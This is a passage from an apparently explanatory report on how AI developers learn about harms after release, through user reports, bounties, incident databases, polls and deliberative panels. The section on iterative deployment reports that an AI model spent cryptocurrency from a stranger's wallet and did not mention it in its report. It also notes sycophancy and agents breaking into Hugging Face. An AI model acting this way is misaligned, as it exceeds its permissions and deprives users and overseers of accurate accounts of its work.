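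The weakest point is probably the first decision. OpenAI doesn't publish its severity scale, a time limit for triage, or the number of similar tickets that would make it suspect a pattern. An honest report can also look false when the dangerous answer is rare. If Heron gives that answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an employee who repeats the question 20 times has a 2 percent chance of seeing it. The employee might reasonably close the ticket, and the colleagues who receive the next five might do the same.

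### Bounties, contests and databases

Developers also pay outsiders to look for faults. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public safety bug bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It covers several kinds of problem, including attacks in which planted text hijacks a user's AI agent, but these attacks qualify only if they work at least half the time. That threshold is sensible for attacks because it keeps staff from spending time on flukes. A similar rule for medical advice would exclude Heron's fault, even though a one-in-1,000 error could reach thousands of people.

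The public programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, but OpenAI handles some of these privately. In July 2026, it made its biology bounty an ongoing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety challenge (OpenAI, 2026). Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public may never learn what they find.

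In a public red-teaming contest, organisers invite people to make a model misbehave. Contestants can show that an attack is possible, but the number of successes depends on how many people entered and how hard they tried, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary users come to harm. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that red-teaming also tends to happen before release and to involve chosen groups.

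All these channels need people to read the submissions. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its open-source bounty after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Chatbots make plausible harm reports just as easy to write.

Independent incident databases collect cases involving any company, mostly from the news. The AI Incident Database held more than 750 incidents when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By September 2026, the numbering on its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, had reached 1,697. Incident 1697, in which a former police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing,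 is a real harm but doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a chatbot.

Narrower databases are more useful for that purpose. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used or probably used AI, 177 of them in 2026. Its compilers warn that their counts show "what got noticed and written up". A British observatory for loss of control over AI recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice June's 158, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). But none of these projects has specialist investigators like those who examine plane crashes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) identifies the same gap in AI incident databases generally.

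### Pooling reports to find a pattern

Triage deals with one report at a time, and a database of news stories leaves out most private experiences. Dai, Raji and colleagues first proposed an alternative in 2025, called aggregated individual reporting. People report their own experiences with one AI system. An administrator pools the reports over time and decides in advance what pattern would lead to action, such as an investigation or a return to the previous model.

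The main precedent for user reports is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which American health agencies run. Patients can report suspected side effects, and manufacturers and health professionals must report some of them. Officials look for side effects that turn up unusually often after a particular vaccine. Another model comes from aviation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes how NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, and how limited immunity from enforcement encourages people in aviation to report voluntarily.

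The number of reports needed depends on how strong the pattern is. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, tested this on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that Covid-19 vaccines occasionally caused in young men. They replayed the vaccine system's reports in the order they had arrived. After each one, they compared every group's share of the reports with its share of vaccinated people. They treated a group as suspicious if the first share was at least two, two and a half or three times the second, depending on the threshold, by a margin too large to be luck.

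Even with 29 groups under examination, men aged 18 to 29 stood out after between 34 and 111 reports, depending on the statistical test and the multiple. Boys aged 12 to 17 stood out after 241 to 612 reports, partly because most of them couldn't get the vaccine until May 2021.

A group might also stand out because its members are quicker to report. The method allows for this with a simple bound:

True relative risk ≥ (share of reports ÷ share of people exposed) ÷ b

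Here b is the largest factor by which the group could be over-reporting compared with the average. If young men account for 1.75 times their expected share of reports, and are at most 1.25 times as likely as others to report a given harm, their risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

The vaccine test was easier than most real searches would be, because the researchers already knew to look for myocarditis and had government figures on who had been vaccinated. A chatbot developer may know roughly who its users are, but an outside organization usually doesn't. The method also finds only groups that are harmed more than others. If Heron gave equally bad advice to everyone, no group would stand out, and the administrator would have to compare Heron with another model or an earlier period.

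Pooling reports is also useless if nobody acts on the result. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes individual complaints to banks, which must answer them. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement or new law that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics have found worrying trends in them. A developer that ran its own system could fix a fault quickly, but it could also keep an embarrassing pattern to itself. An outside group could publish the pattern but would have less data and might run out of money. The researchers knew of no mainstream public system of this kind for AI.

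In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose starting with compulsory company reports on a narrow set of severe events and leaving lesser harms to voluntary reporting. They worry that a broader duty would swamp the system with poor data. Google's experience suggests that voluntary reports can also swamp a system with poor data.

### How many people do 50 reports represent?

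Suppose Heron's developer has confirmed 50 reports of dangerous advice about medicines, each from a different person. To estimate how many people Heron harmed, it must divide 50 by the share of harmed people who report:

| Share who report | People harmed | Rate among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 500 | 1 in 200,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

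The reports alone aren't enough to tell which row is right. In the scribe study, doctors left written comments on 467 of 50,123 appointments, or 0.93 percent, but the share of errors they reported depends on how many errors there were. They made 72 comments about medication errors. If one note in 100 contained such an error, they reported about one error in seven. If one note in ten did, they reported about one in 70.

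A developer can estimate what share of dangerous conversations users report by checking a random sample. Suppose Heron has had 10 million conversations about medicines, and reviewers read 20,000 of them and find ten with dangerous advice. That implies about 5,000 such conversations, with a plausible range of roughly 2,400 to 9,200, so users are reporting around one in 100. The drawback is that strangers, or another AI model, have to read private medical conversations.

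Changes over time are almost as hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain that a count can rise because systems cause more harm per use, because people use them more, or because people report more of the harm. The July jump in loss-of-control incidents could have any of these causes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month, so journalists and researchers may well have been looking harder for such incidents.

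### What users can and can't see

The AI scribes are a good example of users finding a serious problem. Earlier safety studies had mostly used simulated appointments. In real use, doctors reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses, inadequate instructions for gradually reducing a medicine, and conditions the patient didn't have. They could spot these errors because they had been in the room and could compare the note with what people had said.

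Even so, 415 of the 470 doctors never left a written comment, and one doctor left 151. One specialist seems to have written most of the comments in the sleep medicine category. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the comments as evidence that the scribes make dangerous errors, but not of how often they do. Some doctors probably corrected the notes without telling anyone.

Chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm are much harder to monitor this way. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots encouraged American users who raised these subjects, or failed to discourage them. They found two matching incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024. Using figures from OpenAI and data on chatbot use, they estimated the true number of such conversations at about 2.4 million.

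That estimate is rough and may be much too high, because it applies OpenAI's results to every chatbot and takes the failure rate from conversations OpenAI chose for being challenging. But even if it is 100 times too high, there were 24,000 such conversations and only two database entries. A person in crisis may not recognise a bad answer, may be too ashamed to report it, or may die. Families and journalists did uncover individual cases, but somebody had to measure the conversations directly to reveal the scale of the problem.

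The number of incidents would also have given a misleading picture of the trend. Matching entries in the database rose from two to 12 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that bad conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. If they are right, chatbots became safer per conversation, as the failure rate fell from 60 to 33 percent.

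### Releasing a model in order to learn

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from the value of user reports: a developer should release a model early because it will learn things it could not learn otherwise. OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Its defenders would put the argument roughly like this:

1. Real use reveals problems that tests miss.
2. The harms that appear early will be small.
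3. The developer can reverse its mistakes.
4. Therefore, releasing a model gradually and correcting it is safer than keeping it in the laboratory until it seems perfect.

There is good evidence that real use reveals new problems. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* argues that many risks depend so much on context that they may become apparent only after release, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that models may show unexpected abilities by then. Both papers argue for reporting systems, which is a more modest conclusion than releasing models early. OpenAI prefers to deal with manipulation through monitoring for similar reasons.

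But a developer can often learn from a few thousand users what it would learn from 800 million, so the need to observe real use supports a limited preview more than a general release. Nor does that need justify skipping a test the developer already knows how to run, as OpenAI did with sycophancy in April 2025.

The argument also assumes that the developer will hear about the problem. This is less likely with agents, because the user may see only the finished work. SecurityWeek reported that an OpenAI model, short of funds for a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and didn't mention it in its report. The cryptocurrency may have been worthless, but a user who relied on the model's report wouldn't have known to complain. Criminals who use a model successfully won't report it either.

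User reports of harm may not be enough to prompt a decisive response. In spring 2025, Reddit threads described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT seemed to have reinforced people's spiritual delusions. Dai and colleagues write that OpenAI quickly withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update but did not respond as decisively in public to these accounts. They suggest that the delusions were harder to fix, and that separate personal stories were less persuasive than many posts about the same fault. OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance.

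Early harms are usually small when a fault is frequent and mild. If an update makes a model refuse harmless questions, thousands of people will notice on the first day, and most will lose only a few minutes. But keeping early harms small also depends on releasing the update slowly. OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update the day after it began, so nearly all users soon had it.

With rare catastrophes, the first harm may be the largest. In the earlier example of an attack on power stations and hospitals, each month of Heron's general release would cost an expected $250 million, and the developer would learn very little from a month without an attack. A preview limited to trusted testers would cut the risk, and the testers could look for the dangerous ability directly. The developer would still learn from use, without waiting for victims to report harm.

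The claim that mistakes are reversible conflates withdrawing a model with undoing the harm it caused. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can usually withdraw it within a day or so, but it can't undo an overdose or a leak of medical records. A fast rollback limits the number of later victims, but it doesn't help the people whose reports prompted it.

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) emphasises that nobody can recall these models. People can copy the weights indefinitely and can cheaply and easily remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident. A licence can forbid dangerous uses, but it is hard to enforce against someone running a private copy.

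Publishing a model's weights also makes it harder for the developer to learn from how people use it. The developer can't monitor conversations on other people's computers, and a user with a problem may not know whether the original model or somebody's modified version caused it. If the developer does receive a report, it can publish a corrected model, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it.

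The permanence of published weights is also part of their appeal. The campaigner who asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights wanted a model that no company could take away. But if OpenAI agreed, it could no longer move a distressed user to a safer model. Özcan and colleagues recognise that open models benefit research and widen access, and they would allow publication once there is credible evidence that the developer can control the risks. A developer could collect some of that evidence by hosting the model before publishing the weights, while it can still act on what users tell it.

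## Public opinion and considered public judgement

Ratings, complaints and harm reports come mostly from people who have used a model or have already been hurt by one. Polls and panels can include everyone else. Panel members receive information and discuss it before they answer, but a panel takes far more work to organise than a poll.

### Testing, pace and trust

In a June 2026 Verasight poll of 1,690 American adults, 89 percent supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and 80 percent supported letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk (*Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). Every model poses some risk, so it isn't clear which releases the 80 percent would want to block.

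A week earlier, the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a similar idea, a bill that would make companies run safety tests before releasing their most powerful systems. The poll included a short argument from each side. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71 percent supported the bill, 13 percent opposed it and 16 percent weren't sure. Verasight's question on independent review didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, which probably explains part of the gap between its 89 percent and the Institute's 71 percent. The Institute also drew its voters from an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys instead of being chosen at random.

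An older poll asked about a stricter requirement. In 2025, the advocacy group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them, and 76 percent said yes. Nobody can prove that a frontier model poses zero risk, so many of these people may just have wanted thorough tests. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) lists this question straight after one about AI being used to develop weapons or blackmail users. If people answered in that order, they had just been thinking about the worst cases.

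The best recent figures on public views of the pace of AI development come from the AP-NORC Center, which surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 using a randomly recruited panel. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter said the pace was right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

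Few people trust AI companies to handle safety decisions themselves. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 3 percent had a lot. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes to AI had cooled after improving for two years, especially among young adults, who had become more sceptical of how businesses use it.

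Distrust of companies doesn't necessarily mean trust in government. When companies and the government disagree about safety, 49 percent of Verasight's respondents would generally give the government the final say and 16 percent the companies, but 35 percent weren't sure. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said neither political party could be trusted to do a good job on AI.

Nearly all these questions are about general policy. Verasight came closest to a real case when it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion. A developer can learn from polls like these that people want independent checks, but not whether people would want a particular model released once the checks were done.

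### How wording changes the answer

Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In 2025, Verasight asked about a temporary pause on systems that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. The AI Policy Institute gave respondents the option of a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research shows they would be safe. Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of development, including stopping until the safety of powerful systems can be evaluated.

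| Poll | Choice | Share who would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Support or oppose a pause | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Stop, slow down or two other options | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A ban or mandatory guardrails | 21% |

A campaigner could cite Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* as proof that two-thirds of Americans want a pause, while an AI company could cite the 21 percent figure. The polls asked about different proposals in different years, but the two AI Policy Institute figures come from the same respondents on the same day, with almost identical descriptions of the ban.

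The drop from 63 to 21 percent fits a single ranking, with guardrails first, a ban second and no regulation last, so it doesn't show that people were confused. They preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent, guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21, and a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17. Similarly, Quinnipiac found that 47 percent wanted companies to slow down, more than wanted them to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

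The way a question describes its options can also skew the result. The AI Policy Institute writes in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that its central questions included the counterargument. But the question that produced the 78 percent describes guardrails as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, without mentioning drawbacks such as cost or delay, and its "no regulation" option mentions no benefit. When the group asked about government testing for national security and included the critics' case, support was 59 percent, still a clear majority. The two proposals differ, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to wording.

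Very general questions have the opposite problem. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an academic survey, asks people how strongly they agree, from 1 to 7, that "AI requires regulation". Someone could answer 7 because of bioweapons, copyright or a bad experience with an automated job application. The question is useful for comparing people or countries, but a developer deciding whether to release Heron would learn almost nothing from the answer.

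### Where the public and experts differ

In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions about AI. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Only 15 percent of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51 percent of the public.

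The gap between the public and experts nearly disappeared on regulation. About six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much. Experts can expect great benefits from AI and still want someone to supervise the companies that build it. This counts against the view that people want rules only because they don't understand the technology.

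Pew chose its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and the results cover only those who replied. Among these respondents, 60 percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. A developer that consults only experts from its own industry is therefore likely to get more reassuring answers.

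AI researchers and the public don't agree on every kind of regulation. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked both groups how governments should treat AI that has experiences of its own, such as feelings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the public's average support for passing regulation now was 0.81, while the researchers' was −0.09. Both groups rejected doing nothing. However, the question concerned a kind of AI that may not exist, and neither survey asked the two groups whether a company should release a particular model.

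### Why people use AI and want it regulated

A Rutgers University team surveyed 5,154 American adults through an opt-in panel in the summer of 2026 for *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Seventy-two percent had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Fifty-nine percent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while a quarter preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

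At least 31 percent of adults (72 + 59 − 100) must have used AI and also want it strictly regulated, even if every non-user wants strict regulation. Worry is also common among daily users, 48 percent of whom said they were worried about AI.

People can consistently use a chatbot and support a law regulating it, because the two choices have different effects. A programmer who gives up Heron loses a useful tool without reducing the chance that criminals use it against a hospital. A law requiring better safeguards could reduce that chance while letting her keep the tool.

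Use isn't always enthusiasm, either. Nearly a third of employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI.

People can support a safety rule and still object when it affects them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slow down AI development. That wording mentions a drawback, but not a personal one. Some of the same people might complain when a safety filter blocks a question about their blood test, and they could reasonably hold both views if the filter was badly made.

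### How a deliberative panel works

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are two ways of finding out people's considered judgement. Suppose Heron's developer wants advice on the model's hacking ability.

An independent organiser might send invitations to 10,000 random addresses. If 500 people volunteer, the organiser selects a panel of 100 that matches the population in age, income, education and region. Paying panel members and covering childcare makes it easier for people with little free time to attend, but the panel will still contain only people who were willing to come.

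Members then receive a briefing that experts with opposing views have checked. They hear from and question hospital security staff, the developer, independent testers and perhaps someone whose hospital suffered an attack. Between hearings they talk in groups of eight or ten, with a trained facilitator who keeps confident speakers from taking all the time. At the end, they vote on specific options and write down their reasons, including those of the minority.

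The process can easily fail when the organiser gives the panel's recommendations to the developer. A vague recommendation such as "Be careful with hacking" would change nothing, but a release team can act on "Give hospitals access three months before anyone else", or refuse it with an explanation. Before the panel meets, the developer should say who will read the recommendations, when it will reply and which decisions are still open.

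In the example near the start, 70 of 100 panel members supported a staged release of Heron. If the panel behaved like a random sample, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. But panel members influence one another, so one persuasive speaker or a poor briefing could shift the result. Running two or three panels separately would show whether they reach similar conclusions.

Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls are limited mainly by their size. Assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *Position*, and even well-funded deliberative polls reach only a few hundred people. Online systems can include thousands of participants. Some let people vote on one another's statements and then group the voters by opinion, so organisers can look for ideas that appeal to people who otherwise disagree.

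### Public input on how a model behaves

In 2023, Anthropic used a system of this kind in Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment it ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 American adults helped write a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and revise its own answers.

Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements that were irrelevant, duplicated or impossible to carry out, kept those with broad agreement across groups of voters, and turned them into principles. A statement that put the common good above individual rights didn't have enough agreement to be included, and neither did one that put individual liberty above collective welfare.

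About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more emphasis on impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained a model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. The project had little practical effect on Anthropic's products. Claude 3, released in 2024, included one additional principle from it, on respect for disability rights.

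In 2025, OpenAI collected public input on its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked several possible answers to requests on contested subjects and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with what the Spec implied, found that the two mostly agreed, and used the disagreements to propose changes.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes. Participants were more permissive than the Spec about political messages tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI declined to allow these because of the risk of large-scale persuasion. It also held back a change that would have allowed erotica for adults, saying the change was consistent with its aims but needed more work. OpenAI was open about both decisions, and the political one is defensible because the people such messages might manipulate wouldn't be the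 ones asking for them. But OpenAI chose the requests, wrote up the proposals and decided which to accept.

Participants in both projects were asked about a model's behaviour, but not whether Anthropic or OpenAI should release a model, delay it or restrict who could use it. They judged statements or answers individually, without hearing evidence and discussing it together, so the results are closer to detailed public opinion than to considered public judgement.

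### AI agents that speak for people

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) examines whether AI could make discussion possible on a larger scale. The researchers tested AI agents that interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI, the Policy Writer, revises a shared draft as the agents talk. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, and the lead author is also at the University of Chicago.

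The work began with a language model playing invented people with realistic backgrounds, in place of human participants. Agents representing these people held 1,000 discussions on how to govern large groups of AI agents. The proposals included human approval for high-stakes actions and something like whistleblower protection for agents that report other agents. But the agents agreed too easily, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round.

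The researchers therefore switched to a task with winners and losers, in which the agents had to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data. The researchers measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted:

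Similarity = 100 − ½(|b₁ − g₁| + |b₂ − g₂| + |b₃ − g₃| + |b₄ − g₄|)

Here b is the share the person wanted for each priority, and g is the share the group gave it. If someone wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences add up to 40, and the similarity is 80.

Across 5,947 of these discussions, again with invented people, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating preferences as numbers also increased their influence, and honest numbers did so more than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those on Mistral Large had less than those on the other four models. Whether an agent argued with logic or with personal stories made no significant difference.

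A real system with these features would be unfair. Someone who told their agent to be long-winded and stubborn could gain more influence than a neighbour who asked for a brief, polite one, and someone with access to a better model might have a further advantage. Giving everyone the same word limit and model would remove some of this unfairness, but not the effect of speaking order, since one agent has to speak last.

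In the final experiment, 746 Americans took part in all three of the following processes, in random order, with a different kind of involvement in each:

| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, and an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, and one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

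Most participants preferred to speak for themselves. However, their fairness ratings showed no statistically significant difference between direct discussion and the pluralistic agents, and they rated both as fairer than the single AI. Participants generally thought their agent had represented them accurately, though one felt the agent had been "steamrolled". About 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried that people might manipulate such a system to gain undue influence.

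Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, which matches a questionnaire people filled in after each process. The agents closed about 58 percent of the gap in standardised scores on the direct comparison in the table, and 40 percent on ratings given during the discussions. They improved on the single AI by every measure, but how well they substituted for direct discussion depends on the measure used.

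The label "direct discussion" is also somewhat misleading, because each participant talked with four AI agents and no other humans. Participants split evenly when asked to compare the agents with a discussion among humans, but none of them had tried the human version. Their satisfaction also doesn't show that the budgets were good. People who already used or liked AI were more satisfied with all three processes, so recruiting from an online survey platform may have inflated the satisfaction ratings.

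People changed their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion. Some of that change may have occurred because people often answer the same question differently the second time. The rest could come from learning, or from persuasion by Google's model, which played the other speakers and wrote the drafts. A company that used this process to consult the public about its own models would have to show that the rest came from learning.

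The study concerned general policy and used imaginary budgets. Its method might suit release decisions in that an agent could read confidential test results that a company can't show to the public. But people then couldn't check whether their agent had understood the results or been misled by them. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help people find information and express their views, but want humans to do the discussing. The benefits of deliberation, such as changing one's mind after hearing a good reason, are hard to get when an agent debates on one's behalf.

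### Are lay views too uninformed or unstable to use?

Plenty of evidence suggests that the public knows little about AI. The Rutgers team asked people whether 12 statements about the technology were accurate, and the average score was 48 percent, about what guessing would produce. Daily users scored only slightly higher, at 49 percent, although 82 percent of them said they understood the basics.

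This is a strong reason not to ask the public how likely Heron is to break into a hospital network. It is a weaker reason to ignore their wish for independent testing, because people don't need to know how a language model works to judge that companies shouldn't evaluate their own models. The experts Pew surveyed knew far more than the public and were about as worried that regulation would be too weak.

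Deliberation can also reduce the problem. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies of deliberative forums in which participants learned a good deal about the policies under discussion and often moved to more moderate positions. Most of those studies were about subjects other than AI, and Enríquez and colleagues are arguing in favour of deliberation. A panel on AI would need to test its participants' knowledge before and after they deliberate, preferably with a test written by someone other than the developer.

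The evidence on whether public opinion is stable is mixed. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March to September 2026, despite the widely reported break-in at Hugging Face in between. In the Rutgers surveys, overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest also stayed near 46 percent, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent in under two years, while Republicans' rose from 45 to 56 percent. Politics is a more likely cause of this shift than anything people learned about models.

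Views on regulation looked less partisan, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans in favour of strict rules. A developer could reasonably rely on a preference that appears across parties and in several differently worded polls. It should give much less weight to a single striking percentage, particularly if the same people's answers to another question suggested the opposite.

### Who controls the agenda?

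Organisers have a great deal of power over what a panel or survey can conclude. In Anthropic's project, people could add statements, but the organisers decided which ones to remove. In the budget experiment, participants could move money between four priorities but couldn't reject all four or say that a company should stop building more powerful models. The order of speakers and the choice of AI model also affected the result, though neither is relevant to the merits of a budget.

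This can matter even when the organiser is honest. Suppose Heron's developer asks a panel whether hospitals should get access one month or three months before everyone else. The members could discuss the question carefully and fairly, and the developer could then announce that the public supports the release, even though nobody had asked whether to release the hacking ability at all.

Letting participants add options is a partial remedy, and Anthropic's experiment shows that ordinary people will do so. It also helps if critics of the developer choose some of the witnesses, and if organisers publish the briefing, the exact questions and the statements they removed. None of these measures can force a company to follow the advice, and they don't settle whether the public has a right to more than an advisory role.

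A panel on an actual release would also have to work quickly. The few weeks between OpenAI's first warning about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release would hardly have been enough to recruit 100 people, let alone brief them. A developer could keep a trained panel ready, as courts keep lists of jurors, and let some members see confidential evidence under a promise of secrecy. Or it could consult a panel before a model is finished, on questions such as who should get a dangerous ability first and what evidence should be enough to widen access. The members would then answer before they or the company knew how popular the model would be.

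## Acceptable risk and who should set it

Asking a panel what evidence would justify wider access to a model is partly asking how much risk other people should have to bear. Evidence can show how large a risk is, but whether the risk is worth taking also depends on values, such as when a benefit to one person justifies endangering another. Two people could agree that Heron gives attackers a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of shutting down a hospital network and still disagree about whether to release it, and more testing wouldn't settle their disagreement.

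Acceptable risk is the level of remaining risk at which a decision-maker is willing to proceed. Some older industries state it as a number. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

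An engineer can work out whether an aircraft meets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but no test of the aircraft can show whether the limit should be one per 100 million instead. If airlines flew 100 million hours a year (an invented figure), the stricter limit would allow about one such failure every ten years and the looser one about one a year. Somebody had to decide that the stricter limit was worth the cost. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to meet it.

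Values can also affect how an assessor measures risk. Many AI developers estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can hide growth in total risk. If each new model adds 5 percent to the previous model's risk, every release looks minor, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times what it was. The seemingly technical choice of baseline is therefore partly a decision about how much risk to tolerate.

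### What people do and what they say

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to answer the question "How safe is safe enough?" by looking at the risks people already lived with. For various activities, he compared deaths per person per hour of exposure with the average yearly benefit to each person involved. *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, a consultancy's account of his work, summarises his best-known result, that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, such as natural disasters and the transport of hazardous materials.

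Starr's method infers what people want from what they do, an approach known as revealed preference. But people may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. Starr said he was describing the historical balance between risk and benefit, without recommending it.

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly which risks they found acceptable, a method that measures expressed preference. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and judged 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Participants rated either the benefits or the risks, and then said whether each risk was acceptable at its current level. If it wasn't, they said how many times safer the activity would have to be.

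Participants generally considered current risks too high. This is a problem for Starr's approach, because people's behaviour isn't good evidence of what they accept if they live with risks they call unacceptable. When the researchers adjusted the risks to the levels participants wanted, more beneficial activities had higher acceptable risks. So participants were willing to accept more risk for greater benefits, but generally not as much as they thought they currently faced.

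The participants also rated each risk on nine characteristics, such as whether people take it voluntarily and whether it kills many people at once. Two factors explained most of the variation in these ratings. One was dread, or how catastrophic and fatal the risk seemed, and the other was how new and poorly understood it seemed.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 83 Americans recruited online, excluding eight who had not read the instructions. The ranking of risks had hardly changed since the 1970s, but dread had more influence and was more closely connected with whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable. The sample was small, and participants earned $3 for a task that averaged about 90 minutes, so some may have given the later items little thought.

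Participants rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, with average scores of 64 and 50, although cars kill far more people. If they believed that nuclear power caused more deaths each year, statistics should change their minds. But someone who knows the statistics may still think that 100 deaths in one accident are worse than 100 separate deaths, because a disaster can destroy a whole community. An expert who treats this value judgement as a factual error has misunderstood it.

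### Why neither usage nor polls can settle it

For AI, usage figures measure revealed preferences and polls measure expressed preferences. Heron's 100 million users have at most accepted the risks to themselves, although a developer might cite their number as evidence that people have accepted Heron's risks. Many of those users won't know what the risks are, and some use AI because their employer requires it.

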